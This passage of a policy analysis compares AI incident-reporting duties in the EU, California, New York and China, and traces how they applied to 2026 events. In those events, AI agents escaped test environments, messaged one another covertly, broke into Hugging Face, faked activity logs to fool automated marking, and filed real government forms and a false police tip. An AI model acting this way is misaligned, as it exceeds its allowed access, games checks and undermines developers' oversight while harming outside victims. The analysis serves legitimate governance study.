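Article 73 is formally in force, but there are no systems it applies to yet. *Article 113* of the Act sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions because it belongs to Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and the European Union postponed those in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.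 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the start of incident reporting.

A system already on sale by then is exempt from the rules until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the hospital agent counted as high-risk at all, a company that sold it in early 2027 could avoid Article 73 at first, but the exemption might not last long because AI products change often.

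Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where relevant. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

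The Digital Omnibus also changes who will receive some Article 73 reports. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, its reports will go to the AI Office, with exceptions such as AI that helps run an electricity supply. The Office can enter such a company's European premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The preserved data could help investigators establish when a company first knew of an incident. Laube and Böhme identified establishing this as a central difficulty in enforcing any reporting duty.

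### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, which makes it hard for companies to plan. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk if they sign its safety chapter. Providers that do not sign may show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

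| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

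The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

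Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses how to report problems. This gives companies less reason to avoid learning about incidents, because failing to check these sources would itself breach the Code.

The five-day trigger is the Code's most important addition, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, a signatory would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But the Code cannot amend the Act, so a company that had not signed could argue that the escape was not a serious incident until it led to one of the four listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its models'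 escape in July 2026, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

A developer has to report near misses only as part of its report on a serious incident, which must include any connected patterns, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". In the hospital example, the developer would have to mention that the technician stopped the agent at the first hospital, but only because the agent later deleted records at the second.

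Officials can learn about capability findings from other documents. Signatories describe their risk assessments in a report on each model and publish a summary where necessary. They also keep detailed records of their tests and results, which the AI Office can request. The Office could therefore learn that the agent had broken into a practice server, even though the break-in was not a serious incident.

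### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
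2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

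Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of such an incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and the developer learns that they are planning an attack, but nobody has been hurt yet, the theft does not meet that definition as worded, and neither deadline starts.

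The lost hospital records would be a hard case. If a patient's condition worsened because surgeons postponed an operation, the developer might have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The developer's lawyers could argue that an agent that wrongly classed files as duplicates was never out of control, or that the illness, not the delay, caused the injury.

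The phrase "single incident" is also unclear. The agent could ignore commands to stop and destroy $10 million worth of data at each of 200 hospitals over two months. The total damage of $2 billion is well above the limit if this counts as one incident, but each hospital's loss is far below it if they count separately. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), nobody has settled when repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many. The Code lets companies report similar incidents together, but only if they occur within the same reporting period.

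SB 53 separately requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A company may use a model on its own networks for months before selling it. If the hospital agent's developer did so and assessed whether the agent could carry out a major cyberattack, the state would receive a summary before the agent was released.

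A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. However, SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, so a company that skipped its planned assessments could face a penalty.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the act, copies California's definitions of a frontier model and of the four kinds of incident almost word for word. An earlier version set the threshold for serious harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

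New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March but confirms it only on 20 March. Its report to New York is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident on 20 March, making its report due on 4 April. New York would probably receive its report a month earlier, although the two reporting periods differ by only 12 days.

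New York also gives its regulator more control. Large developers must register, renew their registration every two years and share the cost of the office that oversees them. They must send their internal-use summaries at least every three months unless the office agrees to a longer gap, whereas in California they can choose any reasonable schedule. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says the registration website opened on 10 November. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research on AI.

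In both states, members of the public can report incidents as well, but officials only have to review the reports that come from developers.

Penalties are low for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. By Laube and Böhme's rule, a company that considers only costs and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million would report an incident only if revealing it cost less than $500,000. Revealing an incident that involved a death would probably cost more than that. Companies may comply anyway, because a scandal over a cover-up could cost far more than the fine. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but the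 penalty clauses in both laws apply only to larger developers.

### China's wider triggers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they find. If the hospital agent counts as a network product, its maker would also have to report the email trick within two days under the 2021 rules on software flaws. Both duties apply even if no one has been harmed. But a Chinese developer that discovered its agent could find new software flaws by itself would probably not have to report this, although it could have to report a forbidden political answer from its chatbot.

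### Harm usually has to come first

This table sorts the triggers by what must already have happened.

| Trigger | Where | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| The four kinds of serious incident | EU AI Act | Yes, though for fundamental rights a breach of the rules is enough |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | EU Code of Practice | There must be a breach, but nobody need be hurt |
| Stolen or altered weights | California, New York | Yes, death or injury |
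| Catastrophic risk that materialises | California, New York | Yes |
| Loss of control | California, New York | Yes, death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | California, New York | No |
| Assessment of risks from internal use | California, New York | No |
| Illegal content | China | No, but the provider must have found such content |
| Weakness in a network product | China | No |

Seven of the eight kinds of incident in the EU Act and the two state laws require harm. The exception is deception, which Sidhu and colleagues also single out. The EU's rules on "reasonable likelihood" require less proof that AI caused the harm, but they still require harm.

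SB 53's stated purpose is broader than its reporting requirements. According to its opening findings, prompt reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a new capability is not one of the four kinds of incident that developers must report. If the hospital agent learned to break into any server in the state, its developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt or the agent deceived the developer. The state might still learn of the capability through an internal-use summary, or through the summary of risk assessments that large developers must publish when they release a frontier model.

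The deception trigger is also narrow, because it covers only deception that shows a materially greater risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Suppose the hospital agent altered its logs to hide the deleted records from its developer. This would be deception aimed at monitoring, outside a test, but the developer would still have to judge whether it showed that greater risk, and could reasonably decide that it did not.

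The developer must also notice the deception to report it, so a company with weak monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful rival. The EU's Code requires companies to search outside sources for incidents, but neither state law does.

### Models trained below the threshold

Both states' definitions use 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 order. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

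The laws count the computing operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes to the model. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the model falls outside the laws. An update that adds 2 × 10²⁵ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the new version a frontier model even if it is barely more capable than the old one.

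If Anthropic's figures leave out some later training, a few of its models may cross the threshold after all. Outsiders would struggle to check this, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training had typically been too high. Some uses of computing power are also harder to classify, such as running one model to produce training data for another, which the definition does not mention.

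Training one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law's main duties apply only to its frontier models. The whistleblower clauses in SB 53 are an exception and cover general-purpose models of any size if the employer is a frontier developer.

| Duty | A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| Incident report to California | Not required, though SB 53 "encouraged" one |
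| Incident report to New York | Not required |
| Internal-use summaries, both states | Not required |
| Published risk summary at release, both states | Not required |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Applies, because the threshold is 10²⁵ |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | Will depend on the use and not on computing power |
| China's duties | Apply, because they have no computing threshold |

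The gap is therefore mainly in American law. Anthropic could be required to report a deception in one Claude model but not the same deception in another that was equally capable but trained with less computation, though it could still report it voluntarily. The law would cover the models trained with the most computation, which are no longer always the most dangerous.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including this figure, and the legislature can then act. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two favour a test based on computing power, which a company can calculate in advance. Lowering the figure would be the easiest change, but the law would then cover more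 developers, including some with little money and unremarkable models. Another option would be to keep the figure and add any model that shows dangerous abilities on a specified test, so that the law would also cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

### Agents built on open models

Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, wrote *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* in response to New York's law. They argue that a better threshold would still leave out many AI agents, because an agent's danger depends on how much it can do unsupervised, where people use it and which tools it controls. None of these can be determined from the computation used to train the underlying model.

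Many agents run on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Neither state would require a report about such a worm from the developer of the underlying model if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a model above that threshold would have to report any critical safety incident it discovered, but might never discover one, because it cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

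Suppose a small company had built the hospital agent on a downloaded model. The hospital and the company would know about the lost records, but neither would have to tell the state, because neither would be a frontier developer. If anyone had to report the loss, it would be the model's developer, which probably wouldn't know about it.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone from the model's developer to the organisation that uses the agent. That would include what the hospital knew, but it would also extend the law from perhaps 15 companies to many thousands. As with CISA's cyber rule, much of the cost would probably fall on organisations that rarely had anything to report. The EU's approach to high-risk systems falls between the two. Whoever supplies the system must report, whatever model it uses, but only for certain products and uses. A state could adopt a similar rule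 for agents that control hospital networks or power stations, without covering every business that uses a chatbot.

Matias and Zhang also note that there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. California and New York require only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements without explaining the cause. New York can fix this more easily than California because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets its office add requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident.

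### Reports the public cannot read

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests in both states. The reason given in California's law is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report on how the hospital agent escaped its controls, for example, might help someone make another agent do the same.

The secrecy also results partly from changes made to SB 53 during its passage. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version would have made public companies' assessments of the models they use internally. Amendments replaced this disclosure with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

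California will begin publishing annual reports of anonymous, combined information about incidents in 2027, and New York will begin in 2028. An incident early in the year might not appear in a report for almost 12 months. Combining the information also works poorly when there are few incidents. If only one company reports an incident in a year, officials can describe it in enough detail to be useful, which may reveal the company, or say too little for anyone to learn from it.

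Confidentiality should make companies more candid, since a report will not immediately become a headline. Their other main fear is that a report will be used against them in a lawsuit or an enforcement action. Neither state law bars these uses, though CISA's proposal for cyber incidents would. Such protection might make companies' reports franker. In Europe, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the law firm adds that nobody yet knows whether this principle will hold in practice.

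Other hospitals and rival developers may need a report more than the general public does. The hospitals need to know that the agent deletes records, and the developers need to know whether their own agents might do the same. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's may pass one to other government bodies. Neither law requires them to, and neither mentions warning rival developers or likely victims. A confidential warning to hospitals could leave out the technical details, and it would not have to wait for the annual report.

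## How the laws handled the AI incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models were both in force in 2026, when AI agents began accessing computer systems that their developers had never meant them to reach. In July, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but California officials said the attack fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI's agents also caused trouble at a software registry and on an Australian government website, and Anthropic's models filled in forms on live government sites. No law clearly required any of these events to be reported.

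### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its products use. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. One model was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July, during the test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got one looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on a shared software service and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

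These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
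| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion, publishes a notice. It has told law enforcement but does not know whose model was responsible |
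| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI told the victim the same day it learned that its models were responsible, and told the public the next day. But this was 55 days after its staff had first noticed agents on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

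OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by talking to each other, and no reporting law was involved. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly.

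### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company in July and August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

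The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents seemed to want to learn how the test was marked so they could fool the marking. A company that believed the first explanation might just hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents that wanted to fool the marking.

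OpenAI chose the period the investigators studied, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement also kept the investigators from examining how effective the safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. So the report cannot settle whether OpenAI should have acted on the 27 June alert.

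OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have if it had lied.

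They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

### Why California received no report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

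Three of the law's four kinds of incident were easy to rule out. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The third kind covers harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggested harm close to that.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, comes closer to fitting. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the cases they reviewed. But the fakes were mostly aimed at the automatic marking, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. SB 53 also requires that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that it did, because a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists. It could also have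 argued that a few small fakes did not show such a risk. LawAI thinks a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence.

Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so there was still little public evidence on this question. LawAI also could not confirm from public data whether the research model was above SB 53's computing threshold.

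The legislature had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If loss of control was one of those kinds, the earlier wording might have covered the attack. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

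California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the attack, and an executive order called for officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover it. LawAI proposes that developers report any escape from their controls or autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without any argument about catastrophic risk.

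### Why the EU received one

Read literally, the EU's AI Act did not require a report of the attack. Of its four kinds of serious incident, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits, and Bastians and Herbosch point out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

They trace the problem to the Act's history. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not change it when they later added the rules on general-purpose models.

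The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count a "serious cybersecurity breach" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as a serious incident. One example they give is a model that copies out its own weights. Bastians and Herbosch infer that a breach can therefore include an attack by a model as well as one against it. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has a similar trigger. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

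A second difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the research model was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Sol was responsible for about 5% of the activity, but the Act and the Code both cover incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. Bastians and Herbosch therefore argue that Sol's part was enough to make the whole event reportable, including the research model's much larger role. OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident if it had tested only the research model.

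If OpenAI first had reason to suspect its models on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline for such breaches ran out on 25 July.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But in December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The companies may argue that the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks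 during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download components for the Ruby programming language. In May, OpenAI agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or keys, according to Bastians and Herbosch. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September. A week later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

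OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, there was probably nothing serious to report, but if the researchers are right, the case looks more like a small version of the Hugging Face incident. A company decides whether to report based on its own account of the facts, and an authority that receives no report may never hear a different account. In this case the authority did hear one, but only because outsiders had investigated.

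The same month, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), Reuters revealed this in September and reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Hennis argues that the event was too minor to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, since posts on an abandoned website do not amount to serious harm to property.

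It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki event anyway. Euractiv says it did not, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company had sent an incident report. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

### An email to a public inbox

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

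A reporting deadline is best suited to preventing this kind of delay, because the company already knew what had happened and who was affected. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required a first notice about four weeks earlier, and a staged system like NIS2 would have let the company add details later. But New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach would probably have fallen below its threshold, as it did below California's. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office. An Australian website has little connection to the EU market, though the agent's model may have been on sale in the EU.

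A law could also name an office in Australia to receive reports of this kind. If there had been one, OpenAI would have known where to write, and somebody there would have been expecting such messages.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models took during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them.

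One model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that it took about two months to detect and report the tip. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference, because nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip, and better monitoring would have helped much more.

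Neither event looks like a reportable incident under the EU or California definitions. Nobody was hurt, and neither model broke into anything. But in both cases a model that was supposed to be practising took a real action that its developer failed to prevent, and on a different website the consequences might have been serious.

The table compares the five main events. "First notice" means the first time the affected organisation, an authority or the public learned that the company's AI was responsible.

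| Event | When the developer detected it | First notice | Recipient | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Warning signs from May; link found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, then the public; also the EU's AI Office | EU: probably, on the Commission's reading. California: no, according to officials |
| RubyGems, May | Unknown | 11 September, from outside researchers | The public | EU: disputed. California: none apparent |
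| Australian health portal, June | About a month before it gave notice | A month after detection | Australian government | EU: unclear. California: none apparent |
| Visa forms, May to August | Unknown | By October | US government | None apparent |
| False police tip, July | Late September | Early October | Philadelphia police | None apparent |

In a sixth case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta say Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A law that applies only to developers might leave the laboratory with no duty to report, even if it was the first to know about the incident.

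### Seven recommendations from GovAI

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research centre in September 2026, starts from the fact that the public learned of these events only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. Several places already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that lawmakers:

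1. extend mandatory reports to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

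### Near misses

A duty to report near misses would have made the most difference before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had three warnings, and a report on each would have fallen due on these dates:

| Warning | Due with a 72-hour deadline | Due with a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

With a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have arrived before the break-in began on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, only the report on the May events would have arrived by then, and the report on the events of 5 July would have arrived on the day OpenAI discovered its role in the attack.

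A report would have helped only if somebody acted on it. OpenAI already knew on 5 July that its agents had taken over a piece of its software, and it resumed the tests two days later. An office that received the report and could ask hard questions or delay the restart might have changed that.

The wording of the duty would also matter. LawAI suggests that companies report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and any near miss that the developer considers important for public safety. A rule based on what the agents had done would have covered the event on 27 June. Under a rule that relied on the developer's judgment, the staff on call would probably not have considered the event important enough to report, since they did not think the test needed to stop.

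The main drawback would be the number of reports. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in one recent study. An office could easily read that many reports, but OpenAI's review covered millions of runs and describes cheating on tests as a common problem. If agents tried to get past a control in one run out of 10,000, five million runs would produce 500 reports. Companies could reduce the number by reporting repeated attempts with the same cause together, as the EU requires of banks.

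### Training, testing and internal use

The attack on Hugging Face and both of Anthropic's cases happened during tests, and some of OpenAI's earliest warnings came from training. A law that clearly covered testing and training would have settled the argument over whether the EU's rules apply to a model that is not for sale. It would not have been enough in California, where the obstacle was the law's harm requirement.

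LawAI would attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that had trained one model above the computing threshold would then have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including unfinished ones and those trained with less computing power.

One drawback of mandatory sharing would be the risk to trade secrets. OpenAI edited the outside investigators' report to protect its own, removing details of how it had trained and used the research model.

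Another problem is that models are told to hack in hacking tests. If companies had to report every successful break-in during these tests, the reports would mostly describe models following instructions. The law could instead require a report only when a model left the environment or attacked something outside the task. In Anthropic's visa case, submitting the real form would have to be reported, but filling out the practice form would not.

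### Independent investigations

A compulsory investigation of the Hugging Face attack could have covered the warnings in May, the decision to let the test continue in June, and the restart in July, which the voluntary investigation left out. It might also have resolved the conflicting accounts of RubyGems. The visa forms and the police tip were probably too minor to justify a compulsory investigation, unless investigators looked at them together as signs of the same weakness.

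In the voluntary investigation, three people spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of computing, because they had AI agents analyse the records. If a full inquiry used ten times as much, the computing would cost $4 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under two hours, but two such inquiries would use up the whole annual budget of about $8 million that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed for its clearing house. Developers would probably have to pay for the inquiries through a levy like New York's, which would prevent them from choosing or rewarding the investigator.

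The investigators would also need suitable tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues avoided this problem because OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters, but this made them dependent on the company they were investigating.

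### Attribution and records

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its notice on 16 July. Better attribution could have saved four days in that case, and helped the State Department and the Philadelphia police recognise that a form or tip came from an AI test. It might also show whether OpenAI's agents did what the researchers said they did at RubyGems.

An identifying label on each agent's messages would take little effort to add, and would have worked well for the police tip, where the model was apparently not hiding. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's accounts and passed their traffic through outside services, so a label would have been much less useful. For cases like that, the developer would need to keep its own record of every connection out of the test environment and check it when a victim asked.

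Rules on preserving data would support this. Wijk and colleagues were missing parts of many records, often because the system had reset an agent's environment, and they did not have exact times for most of the agents' actions. LawAI suggests that developers keep evidence of an incident for five years.

Storing text costs little. If one agent's record is five million tokens long, at about four bytes per token, it takes up 20 megabytes, so a one-terabyte drive would hold the records of 50,000 agents. Copies of the computers the agents used would take far more space. Protecting the records would cost more than storing them, because they would need to be kept safe from spies who want to learn how the models reason and from the agents themselves. Some agents at OpenAI tried to alter their records, so the company would need to store the records where no agent could change them.

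### A trial safe harbour

A safe harbour might have brought the Australian notice forward, if OpenAI waited partly because it feared the consequences of an incomplete report. It is less likely to have changed the RubyGems case, because a company that believes its agents did nothing harmful sees nothing to report. A safe harbour would have made no difference to the police tip, because Anthropic didn't know about it.

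The EU's handling of the Hugging Face attack shows why a company might want protection when it reports an incident. OpenAI reported the attack and may now face a formal investigation over it. The maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, but the European Commission can still investigate what the report describes. The Commission might have investigated even without the report, since the attack was public.

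Bastians and Herbosch suggest a mild form of protection that needs no new law. The AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring rather than fining them. This would weaken deterrence. If OpenAI had known in June that a prompt report would spare it a fine, it would have had one less reason to stop the test.

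That is a good argument for a trial, if someone decides beforehand how to judge it. Counting reports would not work well, because the number of incidents will probably grow as companies run more agents. A better measure might be the share of incidents uncovered by outsiders that the company had already reported. OpenAI would have failed that test on RubyGems. The time between detection and first notice would also be useful, but with only a handful of serious incidents a year, it could take several years to see a clear change.

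### Fixing the cause and telling others

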